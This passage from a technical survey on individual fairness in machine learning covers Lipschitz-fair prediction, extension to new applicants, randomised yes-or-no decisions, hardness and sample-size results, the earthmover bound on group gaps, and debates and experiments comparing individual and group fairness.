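Each independent sensitive direction removes one degree of freedom from the weights. In the lending example, the requirement 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0 leaves only multiples of (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the lender also wants to protect a second attribute, with sensitive direction (0.8, 0.6). A multiple t × (0.8, −0.6) meets the new requirement only if 0.28t = 0, so t must be zero and every applicant gets the same score. A non-linear predictor must also give everyone the same score, because the two directions span the whole feature space and the distance between any two applicants is therefore zero.

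When the data have more features, more non-constant predictors can satisfy the condition. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) uses the Adult income data with five numeric and four categorical features. It removes one sensitive direction for race and one for sex, which leaves many non-constant predictors.

Whether any fair score is accurate depends on which combinations of the features predict the labels. The lender can still use one combination of income and the neighbourhood index, but it predicts poorly. Suppose that the two features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and that the original scores are the labels. The most accurate fair score is then about 0.77 × (0.8 × income − 0.6 × neighbourhood), which explains 18% of the variation in the labels. The simple projection explains 15%. Because the features are jointly normal, no curved function of the same combination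 does better. The fit is poor because the labels are high when income and neighbourhood are both high, whereas the distance depends only on a contrast between the two.

### Extending fair predictions to newcomers

A lender that has found fair values for the people in its sample still has to score new applicants. Suppose that the values yᵢ in the sample satisfy |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair. The formula

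f(x) = the smallest value, over everyone i in the sample, of yᵢ + L × d(x, xᵢ)

then gives a fair prediction for every possible person x. It reproduces the sample values, because for person j the term with i = j equals yⱼ, and the condition on the sample guarantees that no other term is smaller. To see that f is fair for any x and x′, let i be the person who gives the minimum for x′. By the triangle inequality,

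f(x) ≤ yᵢ + L × d(x, xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ + L × d(x′, xᵢ) + L × d(x, x′) = f(x′) + L × d(x, x′).

Swapping x and x′ gives the other half of the condition. If the predictions are probabilities, capping them at 1 preserves the condition.

This is called the McShane–Whitney extension. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) states it for pseudometrics too, so it covers most fairness distances. The formula gives the highest fair extension, and the largest value of yᵢ − L × d(x, xᵢ) gives the lowest. Every other fair extension lies between them, so the smaller the gap, the more closely the sample determines a newcomer's prediction. Suppose the lender gives A and B a score of 2.0 and C a score of 2.5, with L = 1, and applicant D is at distance 0.5 from all three. The highest fair score for D is 2.5 and the lowest is 2.0.

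The argument fails without the triangle inequality, which Dwork and colleagues do not require in their basic definition. Suppose two people in the sample are at distance 1 and have labels 0 and 1, and a newcomer is at distance 0.1 from both. With L = 1, the newcomer's prediction would have to be both at most 0.1 and at least 0.9. The sample satisfied the condition, but the lender has to revise a decision about someone already in it once the newcomer applies.

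Raw labels rarely satisfy the condition. If the label is 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default, two similar borrowers with different outcomes are enough to violate it. One therefore first fits fair values to the labels, then extends those values. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2011), in *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension*, use this approach for distances in general, without considering fairness. Convex programming solves both stages, but the computing time grows with the cube of the sample size, so they designed a faster approximate method.

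### Yes-or-no decisions

The extension formula produces graded predictions, but the condition is much more restrictive for a deterministic rule that answers only yes or no, coded as 1 and 0. If two people are less than 1/L apart, their predictions must differ by less than 1, so they must get the same answer. The same is true of any two people linked by a chain of people with steps shorter than 1/L. In a connected feature space, where distance varies continuously with the features, such a chain links every pair of people. A deterministic rule that satisfies the condition must therefore accept everyone or refuse everyone.

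With L = 2, a yes-or-no rule satisfies the condition if there is a gap in the population, so that every accepted person is at least 0.5 away from every refused person. Such a gap is unlikely for income, where somebody usually falls just short of any cut-off. Another way to satisfy the condition is to give people graded chances of acceptance and draw the decisions at random.

How the lender draws its random decisions affects how often similar applicants get different answers. If the lender makes a separate draw for each of the two applicants with chances of 0.51 and 0.49, they get different answers about half the time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) examines an alternative in which the lender draws a single threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose chance is at least that high. The two applicants then get different answers only if the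 threshold falls between 0.49 and 0.51, which has a probability of 0.02. Applying again does not change the answer, because the threshold is fixed after the draw.

Fairness here holds on average over possible thresholds. Once the lender has drawn one, the rule has a sharp cut-off. Exact fairness also requires infinitely many possible thresholds. Wu and colleagues show that if the lender picks at random from N yes-or-no rules, at least one of them non-constant, there are arbitrarily close pairs of people who get different answers with probability at least 1/N. This is because two people on either side of a jump in the non-constant rule get different answers whenever that rule is picked. With a thousand rules, the minimum probability is 0.001, which may be small enough to ignore.

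A single threshold also has a practical drawback, because if every applicant has a chance of 0.5, the lender accepts all of them or none. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by sorting people at random into buckets and giving each bucket its own threshold. The chance that two people land in different buckets equals their distance, so similar people usually share a threshold. In the worst case, this raises the permitted gap from d to 1.5d, plus a small constant. In one of their examples, there is a 75% chance of drawing a rule that gives both people the same answer in at least 76% of pairs within distance 0.05. The method works only for distances that allow this kind of sorting, but many standard ones do.

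### Why fairness in a sample may not carry over

Dwork and colleagues find the best fair predictor for a given set of people. Rothblum and Yona instead study a learner that sees a random sample and must be fair to the whole population. The learner can calculate the distance between any two people.

A predictor can be perfectly fair on a sample and still be unfair to people outside it. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a small group. A random sample of 1,000 people contains nobody from that group about 90% of the time. In such a sample, a predictor that refuses the whole group and treats everyone else fairly appears perfectly fair. In principle, one could check every possible pair of people, but with 100 yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible people, which makes far too many pairs to check.

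One can avoid this check by using a predictor that is fair by construction, such as the extension formula, but it is hard to keep such a predictor accurate. Rothblum and Yona prove that for some distances no efficient algorithm can combine perfect fairness with any useful accuracy, even if a predictor with both properties exists.

### The hidden counterparts

In the simplified version of the construction, each person is represented by a list of n plus or minus signs, and all lists are equally likely. The first sign is the label. Without the fairness condition, a linear rule that outputs the first sign makes no mistakes.

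The distance uses a published string of 2n bits and a public function G, which turns n − 1 bits into 2n bits. For two people with opposite labels, comparing their remaining n − 1 signs gives a pattern of bits, with 1 where the signs differ and 0 where they agree. The distance between them is 0 if G turns this pattern into the published string, and 1 otherwise. The distance between any two different people with the same label is also 1.

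The published string can come from either of two sources.

- **G produced it from a secret pattern.** Everyone then has a counterpart, whose first sign is opposite and whose other signs differ exactly where the secret pattern has a 1. Counterparts are at distance zero, so a fair predictor gives both the same probability p of "plus". It is off by 1 − p for one and by p for the other, which averages 1/2. This holds for every pair of counterparts, so every perfectly fair predictor has an error of exactly 1/2.
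- **The string is random.** There are then almost certainly no counterparts. With n = 100, G has at most 2⁹⁹ outputs among 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the chance that a random string is one of them is at most 2⁻¹⁰¹. All distances are 1, every predictor is fair, and the linear rule is both perfectly fair and perfectly accurate.

G is a pseudorandom generator, so no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell its outputs from random strings. Such generators exist if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, a standard assumption in cryptography. An efficient learner must then produce accurate predictors about equally often in both cases, since otherwise one could use it to tell the strings apart. But when counterparts exist, every accurate predictor is unfair. A learner that guarantees perfect fairness must therefore have an error near 1/2 in both cases, even though the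 perfect rule is available in one of them.

A random sample almost never contains two counterparts, so its labels satisfy the condition and can be extended to everyone with the extension formula. But nearly every person outside the sample is at distance 1 from everyone in it. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the fair predictions for such a person range from 0 to 1. The resulting predictor is fair to everyone and fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions for people outside the sample are uninformative.

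The obstacle is computing time, since an exponential-time algorithm could check all pairs and find whether counterparts exist. Rothblum and Yona also prove a version in which the two classes are far apart in feature space, so a narrow margin between them is not the cause. They acknowledge that the distances are arguably contrived. The theorem shows that no efficient learner can be perfectly fair and competitive for every distance, but it leaves open whether one exists for the distances people would choose.

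### Approximate metric-fairness

Rothblum and Yona respond by relaxing the condition. A predictor f is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

P( |f(x) − f(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ) ≤ α.

The slack γ allows pairs to exceed the bound by a small amount, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed it by more than γ. Setting both to zero essentially restores the original condition, with L absorbed into d.

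This version does carry over from a sample. Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into pairs so that nobody appears twice, which makes the pairs independent, and count the violations. For a class of predictors, a sample of size

m = O( r² × ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² × ε_γ²) )

is enough to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that every predictor in the class that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-fair in the population. The number r measures how flexible the class is, based on how well its predictors can match purely random labels. The extra slack ε_γ is there because a violation is all-or-nothing: a tiny change in a prediction can turn a fair pair into an unfair one. The proof replaces this jump with a steep ramp, and the width of the ramp becomes extra slack.

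Halving both ε_α and ε_γ multiplies the required sample by 16. The constants in the proof are also large. For linear predictors at 95% confidence, with both values set to 0.05, the bound requires a sample of about 1.3 billion people. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, so the result is a better guide to how the required sample grows than to its actual size.

### Learning linear and logistic predictors

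A large enough sample does not make the best fair predictor quick to find. The share of violating pairs is awkward to optimise, because the average of two acceptable predictors may be unacceptable. Rothblum and Yona therefore limit the average size of the violations in the sample:

average of max(0, |f(x) − f(x′)| − d(x, x′)) ≤ τ.

When two linear predictors keep the average violation at or below τ, any average of the two does too, so standard convex optimisation can find the most accurate linear predictor within this limit. Setting τ = α × γ guarantees approximate fairness on the sample, because if predictions differed by more than the pair's distance plus γ for more than a share α of the pairs, the average violation would be above α × γ. With α = γ = 0.1, the average violation may be at most 0.01.

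The limit also excludes some predictors that are approximately fair. For example, a predictor that exceeds the distance by 0.5 on 5% of pairs is acceptable under α = γ = 0.1, but its average violation of 0.025 is over the limit. The learner's accuracy is therefore guaranteed only relative to predictors that meet a stricter standard. These always include the perfectly fair predictors in the class, so the learner does about as well as the best of them or better.

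Linear predictors have the form f(x) = (1 + wᵀx)/2, where w and x have length at most 1. This keeps the predictions between 0 and 1, but they can rise by at most 1/2 per unit of distance in feature space. An employer who wants to hire nearly everyone above a quality threshold and nearly no one below it needs something steeper. Logistic predictors pass wᵀx through an S-shaped curve,

1 / (1 + exp(−4ℓ × wᵀx)),

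whose steepest slope is ℓ, up to some maximum L. (This L describes the predictor's steepness in feature space, whereas the Lipschitz constant multiplies the similarity metric.) At 1/ℓ above the middle of the curve the probability is already 98%.

The curve makes the fairness limit non-convex again, so Rothblum and Yona search a larger class of predictors that are linear in an infinite-dimensional space, using a kernel to keep the calculation finite. This class contains close approximations to every logistic predictor, and the fairness limit is convex within it. The resulting learner takes polynomial time for any fixed L, but its sample size and running time grow exponentially with L. With L = 3 and permitted errors of 0.1, the formula gives a sample size above 10⁵⁸. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in theory, and researchers who train fair predictors in practice use other methods.

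### What the relaxation gives up

Approximate metric-fairness does not guarantee fair treatment for any particular individual. With α = 0.01, a predictor can satisfy the condition while treating a group that makes up 0.5% of the population unfairly relative to everyone else, because just under 1% of random pairs include someone from that group.

Rothblum and Yona show that if α₁ × α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than a share α₂ of the population. With α = 0.01, at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than 10% of others, and at most 2% relative to more than half. Unlike statistical parity, which covers only the groups one names, this gives some protection to every sufficiently large group.

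How much approximate fairness protects anyone depends on how many pairs are similar. If only 1% of random pairs are close enough for the distance to limit their predictions, a predictor can violate the limit for every one of them and still be approximately fair with α = 0.01. The hidden counterparts are an extreme case. With n = 100, two random people are counterparts with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the rule that predicts from the first sign alone is approximately fair for any realistic α. Yet it gives everyone the opposite prediction from the one person who counts as identical to them. The relaxation makes the task easy because it lets a predictor ignore the comparisons that made it hard. A regulator who adopts it would need to set α well below the share of pairs that are similar.

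The relaxation also makes a complaint of unfairness harder to prove. A single pair that violates the condition is no longer enough, because it may belong to the share of pairs allowed to violate it. Proving that the predictor is unfair requires evidence about the whole population.

### Distances that avoid the hardness result

Rothblum and Yona leave open whether the hardness in their theorem can be avoided for natural classes of distances. Work on Lipschitz regression, which does not deal with fairness, partly answers this question. The decisive property is how many separate neighbourhoods the distance creates. One measure of this is the doubling dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-radius balls that may be needed to cover a ball. It is small for points on a line. When each person has a hidden counterpart, a ball of radius 1 contains the whole population, but a ball of half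 that radius contains only one person and their counterpart. Covering everyone takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the smaller balls, so the dimension is n − 1, and almost everyone has no neighbour in a sample of feasible size.

If the dimension is low, a fairly small sample contains someone close to almost any new person. A method can then fit the most accurate values that satisfy the condition for all pairs in the sample, and extend them to everyone else. The result is perfectly fair to the whole population by construction, and Gottlieb and colleagues' bounds show that accuracy on the sample carries over to the population better when the dimension is lower. In a version of their framework related to differential privacy, Dwork and colleagues found that the error of any fair predictor grows with the doubling dimension.

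Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, give an explicit predictor with no optimisation step. It splits the sample in two and, for each person in the first part, averages the labels of nearby people in the second part to reduce noise. It then extends these averages to everyone by taking the midpoint between the two McShane–Whitney formulas. The resulting predictor satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every possible sample, even if the averages do not. If the true relationship between features and outcomes also satisfies the condition, the predictor is close to that relationship everywhere, with high probability.

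Reaching an error of about ε requires roughly ε^−(s+2) people, where s is a measure of dimension. The lender's distance after projection has one dimension, so halving the error requires about 8 times as many people. With ten dimensions, it would require about 4,096 times as many. The theorem also assumes that the noise in the labels does not depend on the features. This assumption can be reasonable for an outcome such as income, but not for repaid-or-defaulted labels, whose spread depends on the probability of repayment.

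## When fair treatment of individuals also gives equal outcomes for groups

A predictor can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people and still accept far more members of one group than of another. Dwork and colleagues proved exactly how large this difference can get, which depends on how far apart the groups are under the similarity metric.

### The earthmover theorem

Call the groups S and T, and write S(x) and T(x) for the share of each group with features x. If f(x) is the probability of accepting someone with features x, the groups' acceptance rates differ by

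gap = Σ S(x) × f(x) − Σ T(x) × f(x).

Statistical parity requires a gap of zero. To find the largest gap a fair f can create, picture each group's distribution as heaps of earth. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape S's heaps into T's:

d_EM(S, T) = the smallest possible value of Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the amount of earth moved from x to y. If d satisfies the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1, and the output distance is total variation, then

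largest gap = d_EM(S, T).

Suppose a lender scores each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. Half of group S scores 0.2 and half scores 0.4. Half of group T scores 0.5 and half scores 0.7. Moving the 0.2s to 0.5 and the 0.4s to 0.7 shifts everyone in S by 0.3. No plan has a shorter average move, because every plan must raise the average score from 0.3 to 0.6. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.3, which is also the largest gap in acceptance rates that a fair predictor can create. Accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score produces this gap, with acceptance rates of 30% for S and 60% for T. Other fair predictors can create smaller gaps, and a constant predictor creates none.

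Two groups with equal averages can still get different outcomes. If half of S is at 0.2, half is at 0.8 and all of T is at 0.5, both groups average 0.5, but the earthmover distance between them is 0.3. A lender who accepts people with probability |x − 0.5| satisfies the individual fairness condition but accepts 30% of S and nobody from T.

### Why the theorem holds

One half of the proof takes a few lines. Let h be any plan that turns S into T. The amounts leaving each x add up to S(x) and the amounts arriving at each y add up to T(y), so

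gap = Σ h(x, y) × (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y).

The gap is therefore at most the cost of any plan, including the cheapest.

The other half shows that some fair predictor reaches this bound. Finding the fair predictor with the largest gap is a linear program with the limits f(x) − f(y) ≤ d(x, y). Every linear program has a dual, a second program that has one variable for each limit and the same optimal value. Here those variables are the amounts h(x, y), and the dual minimizes the total of amount times distance needed to turn S into T. The dual allows earth to travel through intermediate points, but by the triangle inequality this never lowers the total.

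The dual also omits the constraint that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If no distance exceeds 1, the values of f differ by at most 1, so adding a suitable constant to all of them brings them into this range. If some distances exceed 1, replacing each of those with 1 leaves the set of fair predictors unchanged, and the theorem then holds exactly for the capped distance.

The same bound covers decisions with more than two outcomes. For the relative ℓ∞ distance, which compares ratios of probabilities, Dwork and colleagues prove only that the gap is at most d_EM, and they leave the exact value as an open question. The bound can be loose. If two people are at distance 0.2, the bound allows their acceptance probabilities to differ by 0.2, but under this output distance the largest possible gap is about 0.10, reached at probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

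For unbounded scores, the largest gap between group averages is L × d_EM, and no cap is needed. In the earlier lending example, the ethnic majority averages 1.0 higher on income and 1.1 higher on the neighbourhood index, and the two groups' distributions have the same shape. The earthmover distance is therefore the length of this shift. It is 1.49 under Euclidean distance and |0.8 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 1.1| = 0.14 under the distance that ignores the sensitive direction. The projected score has L = 0.5, so its group averages can differ by at most 0.07, which is the gap that remained after projection.

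The guarantee is weaker for cut-offs than for averages. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, shows that the shares of the two groups below any cut-off differ by at most 2√(C × L × d_EM), where C limits how densely the scores can cluster. With C = L = 1 and an earthmover distance d_EM of 0.01, the averages differ by at most 0.01, but the shares below a cut-off could differ by up to 0.2 under this bound.

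### Fair affirmative action

When the groups are far apart, the Lipschitz condition guarantees little about group outcomes. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which group S makes up 10% of a population of 1,000 and the metric sorts people into two distant clusters, for instance by credit score. The lower cluster holds 90 members of S and 90 of T, and the upper cluster holds 10 of S and 810 of T. The condition allows a lender to show a better loan only to the upper cluster, so that 10% of S and 90% of T see it. A hostile lender could also show the lower cluster an insulting message instead of a loan offer, which would drive away most of S but few of T.

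Also requiring parity makes the predictor useless. If people in the lower cluster see the better loan with probability p and those in the upper cluster with probability q, parity requires 0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q. This holds only if p = q, so everyone has the same chance of seeing the better loan.

Dwork and colleagues therefore propose "fair affirmative action", which enforces parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups.

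1. Match each member of S to members of T, with a probability for each match. The matches must cover T evenly, up to a tolerance ε, and similar members of S must have similar matches. Among the matchings that qualify, choose one with the smallest average distance.
2. Find the best fair predictor for T alone, using a loss function that also counts the losses on the members of S matched to each person.
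3. Treat each member of S like one of their matches, drawn at random.

The result satisfies parity up to ε, and violations of individual fairness between the groups are limited on average. For each member of S, the violation is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment from any member of T exceeds the distance between them. The average violation over S is at most the average distance of the matching.

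In the worked case, the two kinds of applicant in S are 0.2 apart, so their match probabilities may differ by at most 0.2. One optimal matching sends the applicants at 0.2 to the 0.5s with probability 0.6 and to the 0.7s with probability 0.4, and swaps these probabilities for the applicants at 0.4. Suppose the predictor for T accepts each person with probability equal to their number.

| Group | Creditworthiness | Chance with the largest gap | Chance under fair affirmative action |
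|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both groups now have an acceptance rate of 60%. Only the applicants at 0.4 and 0.5 violate the Lipschitz condition, because they are 0.10 apart but their chances differ by 0.12. An applicant at 0.2 also has a better chance than one at 0.5, which many people would find more objectionable than the violation. The condition allows this because it limits only the size of a difference, not its direction.

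Dwork and colleagues say that the matching protects against a company that deliberately picks the wrong members of S. That protection is incomplete here because every member of S is below every member of T, so all matchings have the same average distance of 0.3. A matching that gives the applicants at 0.2 the higher chance is therefore also optimal, although the condition within S keeps their advantage small. The method should include a rule that breaks such ties in favour of the better qualified.

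They also suggest replacing the metric with one that stays close to the original but brings the groups together. This fits the view that recorded qualifications understate the potential of people who had fewer opportunities. In the worked example, adding 0.3 to everyone in S would make the groups identical, much as some colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants.

### The price of parity in accuracy

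If outcomes differ between groups, parity makes some error unavoidable, similar to the least possible error for two people. Zhao proves that when a predictor satisfies parity, the two groups' errors add up to at least the earthmover distance between their outcomes. With mean absolute error, the sum is at least the difference between the groups' average outcomes. Under parity, both groups have the same distribution of predictions, and each group's error is at least the distance from its outcomes to that distribution. By the triangle inequality, these two distances add up to at least the distance between the groups' outcomes.

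If the numbers in the worked case are the true outcomes, the two groups' errors add up to at least 0.3. The overall error can be much smaller when one group is small. If S is 10% of the population, a predictor that is exactly right for T and scores everyone in S 0.3 too high satisfies parity with an overall error of only 0.03. Zhao warns that a minority can bear almost all of the loss in accuracy, and recommends weighting both groups' errors equally. In this example, though, the error raises the minority's scores, and it is an error only if the recorded outcomes are right.

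Zhao shows that individual fairness also limits how much prediction error can differ between groups. Under the Lipschitz condition, two groups' mean absolute errors differ by at most √(L² + 1) times the earthmover distance between their joint distributions of features and outcomes. Two groups with the same features can therefore still be far apart if their outcomes differ.

Zhao tested a related training method on 1,823 records of law students, with gender as the protected attribute and undergraduate grades as the outcome. The method penalises the earthmover distance between the representations of men and women inside a neural network. Over five runs, the largest difference between the shares of men and women with predictions below any cut-off fell from 0.30 to 0.05 on average, while overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. The gap between the groups' errors fell from 0.011 to 0.006.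 Zhao did not report how the method treated similar individuals.

### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* gives a short argument that individual and group fairness conflict. The smallest adjustment that makes an unequal predictor satisfy parity depends on group membership, so two people with the same original prediction can get different final ones, as in the rank-based method of Feng and colleagues. If the two people also have the same features apart from the sensitive attribute, their final predictions violate the Lipschitz condition for every constant. The argument assumes a metric that puts them at distance zero, and most of the philosophical disagreement is about that assumption.

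Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that ought to drive a decision from the features that someone has recorded. A college may want students with grit, but all it has is a score from a survey. They define fairness as similar decisions for people whose true qualities are similar. Since nobody can observe these qualities directly, any claim that a predictor is fair needs an assumption about them. They describe two:

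- "What you see is what you get": distances between people's recorded features are nearly the same as distances between their true qualities.
- "We're all equal": the groups have similar true qualities, whatever the records show.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the records overstate that group's reoffending, and a model trained on those records will probably discriminate against the group.

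In the worked case, if the records are accurate, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.3, and the lender can accept 30% of one group and 60% of the other. If the groups are really equal, the true distance is 0, and every predictor that is fair by that distance satisfies parity. People who accept the same principle of fairness may therefore disagree about parity because they disagree about whether the groups really differ.

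Neither assumption holds if the records understate group S by 0.1 and a difference of 0.2 is real. Even if the groups are equal overall, we still don't know which individuals are similar. The applicants recorded at 0.2 and 0.4 might truly be at 0.5 and 0.7, or at 0.7 and 0.5. In either case, a lender can satisfy parity and still treat the wrong people as similar. Accurate records can also reflect injustice, for instance if bad schools have lowered people's earnings.

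Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, opens with the example of an employer who adjusts a hiring model so that it no longer favours men. A man who then misses out on an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Binns argues that the two sides need not hold conflicting principles. Individual fairness rests on consistency, the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, and group fairness usually rests on egalitarianism. One egalitarian view, luck egalitarianism, holds that people should not be worse off through bad luck. In a passage quoted in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Binns reasons that an allocation free of luck also has to be consistent.

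On this view, the employer should ask how the candidates came by their qualifications. If the women had fewer opportunities, the same qualifications are evidence of greater ability or effort, and the employer can rank the women higher and still be consistent. If everyone had the same opportunities, the egalitarian case for adjusting the model is weaker. Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as unique individuals. Any model treats everyone with the same features alike, so individual fairness is a kind of group fairness with very small groups.

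The argument is weaker when the case for parity does not depend on past bad luck. A police force may want its officers to reflect the local population so that residents trust it, even if all candidates had equal opportunities. Parity and consistency can then require different hires. Binns expects few situations in which both measures apply and conflict, but does not deny that they can clash in practice.

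### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that a group-level condition can serve in place of the individual one. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait that the model predicts, such as defaulting on a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The average scores must therefore not differ by more than the base rates do, which is a Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of individuals. They also must not differ by less, which rules out parity in average scores whenever base rates differ. Eva defends this second part with the example of women who reoffend much less than men but receive similar risk scores.

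Eva's argument has two main premises. One is that there is no principled way to measure how similar two individuals are, whereas base rates provide a natural measure for groups. The other is that group conditions detect unfairness at least as well in the cases that motivated Dwork and colleagues.

In the worked case, suppose each applicant's number is their true probability of repaying, and the model predicts repayment. The base rates are 30% for S and 60% for T, so base rate tracking allows average scores to differ by at most 0.3. The earthmover theorem gives the same limit because every member of S is below every member of T. The limits can differ when the groups overlap. If half of S is at 0.2, half is at 0.8 and all of T is at 0.5, both base rates are 50%, so base rate tracking allows no gap, but the Lipschitz condition allows a gap of 0.3.

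The individual condition is stricter in other cases. If the lender swaps the scores of the applicants at 0.2 and 0.4, group S keeps its average score of 0.3 and base rate tracking still holds. But the applicant at 0.4 now scores 0.2 while one at 0.5 scores 0.5, which violates the Lipschitz condition. Eva concedes that base rate tracking misses such swaps, which are typical of the self-fulfilling prophecy. He replies that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would detect them if they were common. But one swap barely changes a group's error rates, so these measures don't help a single applicant whose score the lender has swapped.

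The premise about similarity can also be challenged, because base rates usually come from recorded outcomes, and prejudiced records distort them just as they distort a metric. Eva replies that a condition on predictions should be used to assess the algorithm, not the process that produced its data, and that decision-makers can still favour a disadvantaged group when they act on the predictions. A defender of individual fairness could give the same reply about an imperfect metric.

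### Experiments that measure both kinds

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* tests models that link people in a graph and make the features of linked people more similar before classifying them. Some graphs link each person to their nearest neighbours or to everyone within a fixed radius, and others link people through the average of their group. The paper measures individual unfairness as inconsistency, which is the average difference between a person's prediction and the mean prediction for their five nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance.

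In 100 simulations, each with 5,000 people, the nearest-neighbour graphs lowered median inconsistency by about a third compared with logistic regression. They did not improve parity, and the graph based on group averages, which in theory should have equalised outcomes, did worst. The results were better on three real datasets: German credit, COMPAS and Adult. The table shows average changes from logistic regression, in percentage points.

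| Graph | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −1.7 | −13.2 | −4.5 |
| Fixed radius | −1.4 | −5.8 | −0.8 |
| Group averages | −2.7 | −11.0 | −1.7 |
| Nearest neighbours and group averages | −1.6 | +0.9 | −2.7 |
| Fixed radius and group averages | −0.1 | +6.4 | −0.5 |

The nearest-neighbour graph improved both kinds of fairness, which the researchers attribute to neighbourhoods that contain members of both groups. This fits the earthmover theorem, since smoothing across groups brings the groups closer together. However, the figures for the gap are uncertain by 4 to 5 points, and the researchers chose settings that scored well on accuracy and both fairness measures combined. The Lipschitz constant, which they estimated from the 99th percentile of the ratios of prediction gaps to distances, hardly changed.

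An individual measure can also improve for reasons unrelated to fairness. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, trained classifiers on anonymised versions of Adult, COMPAS and a third dataset on income, and repeated each experiment 40 times. One of their methods, k-anonymity, makes features coarser and deletes some records until each remaining person shares their recorded features with at least k − 1 others. In Adult, with k = 100, the gap between men and women in the true positive rate rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. The gap in positive predictions rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68. (The abstract describes the damage to group fairness as up to four orders of magnitude, but the first of these increases is only fourfold.)

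Over the same range, the average difference between predictions for similar people fell almost to zero, reaching that level by k = 10. Arcolezi and colleagues explain that anonymisation makes people look alike, so a classifier automatically gives them the same prediction. They warn against reading this as more equitable treatment. If coarser features put most women in one category and most men in another, neighbours get similar predictions while the predictions for the two groups move further apart. A measure based on the largest ratio of the difference between two people's predictions to the distance between those people mostly got worse for k between 2 and 50, so whether anonymisation appears to improve or worsen individual fairness depends on the measure.

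The evidence on methods designed for both kinds of fairness is still narrow. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review from February 2026, lists 16 works that address both, including the papers by Dwork and colleagues and by Binns. Nine use the Adult dataset, nine use German credit and eight use COMPAS. Nine provide public code, and only one systematically compares fairness, accuracy and computing cost. Most of the methods build fairness into training, often by adding separate penalties for group gaps and for inconsistent treatment of individuals. Users can adjust these penalties to choose a compromise, but the review finds little guidance on how to set them.

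The review also suggests that Lipschitz constraints can reduce group disparities when the groups occupy well-separated regions of feature space. By contrast, the earthmover theorem implies that a fair predictor may create a larger gap between groups that are further apart.

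## Training and testing predictors under a given distance

Dwork and colleagues trained their predictor with separate limits for every pair of people. This becomes impractical for neural networks and large datasets, so most later methods use a penalty instead. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × unfairness,

where unfairness is a number calculated from the predictions and λ sets how much it counts. A penalty discourages violations of the Lipschitz condition but does not rule them out, so the finished predictor still needs a test.

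### Penalties on pairs of people

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, designed penalties of this kind for linear and logistic regression. They split the sample into two groups, with n₁ and n₂ members, and compare members i of the first group with members j of the second. If w·x is the predictor's weighted sum of the features, the individual penalty is

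(1 / n₁n₂) × Σ ω(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)²

and the group penalty is

[(1 / n₁n₂) × Σ ω(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)]².

The weight ω is larger when the two people's recorded outcomes y are closer. Berk and colleagues rescale numeric outcomes to a standard deviation of 1 and use the weight exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). For yes-or-no outcomes, the weight is 1 if the outcomes match and 0 otherwise.

The individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, so differences in opposite directions cannot cancel. Suppose four borrowers have the same outcome. The two in the first group score 1 and 3, and the two in the second both score 2. The four differences between the groups are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the individual penalty is 1 and the group penalty is 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, a hybrid penalty lets differences cancel only among people with the same outcome.

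Neither formula contains a similarity metric. Two people count as similar if their outcomes are similar, whatever their features. This avoids choosing a distance, but it relies on the recorded outcomes as a measure of merit. If a prejudiced clerk recorded a woman's repaid loan as a default, the penalty would compare her with men who defaulted. It also doesn't measure unequal treatment of two women. The penalty is nonzero even for a perfect predictor. If two people's outcomes differ by one standard deviation, the weight is 0.37, and predicting both outcomes correctly adds 0.37 to the sum. A constant predictor makes every penalty zero, so predictions approach a constant as λ grows.

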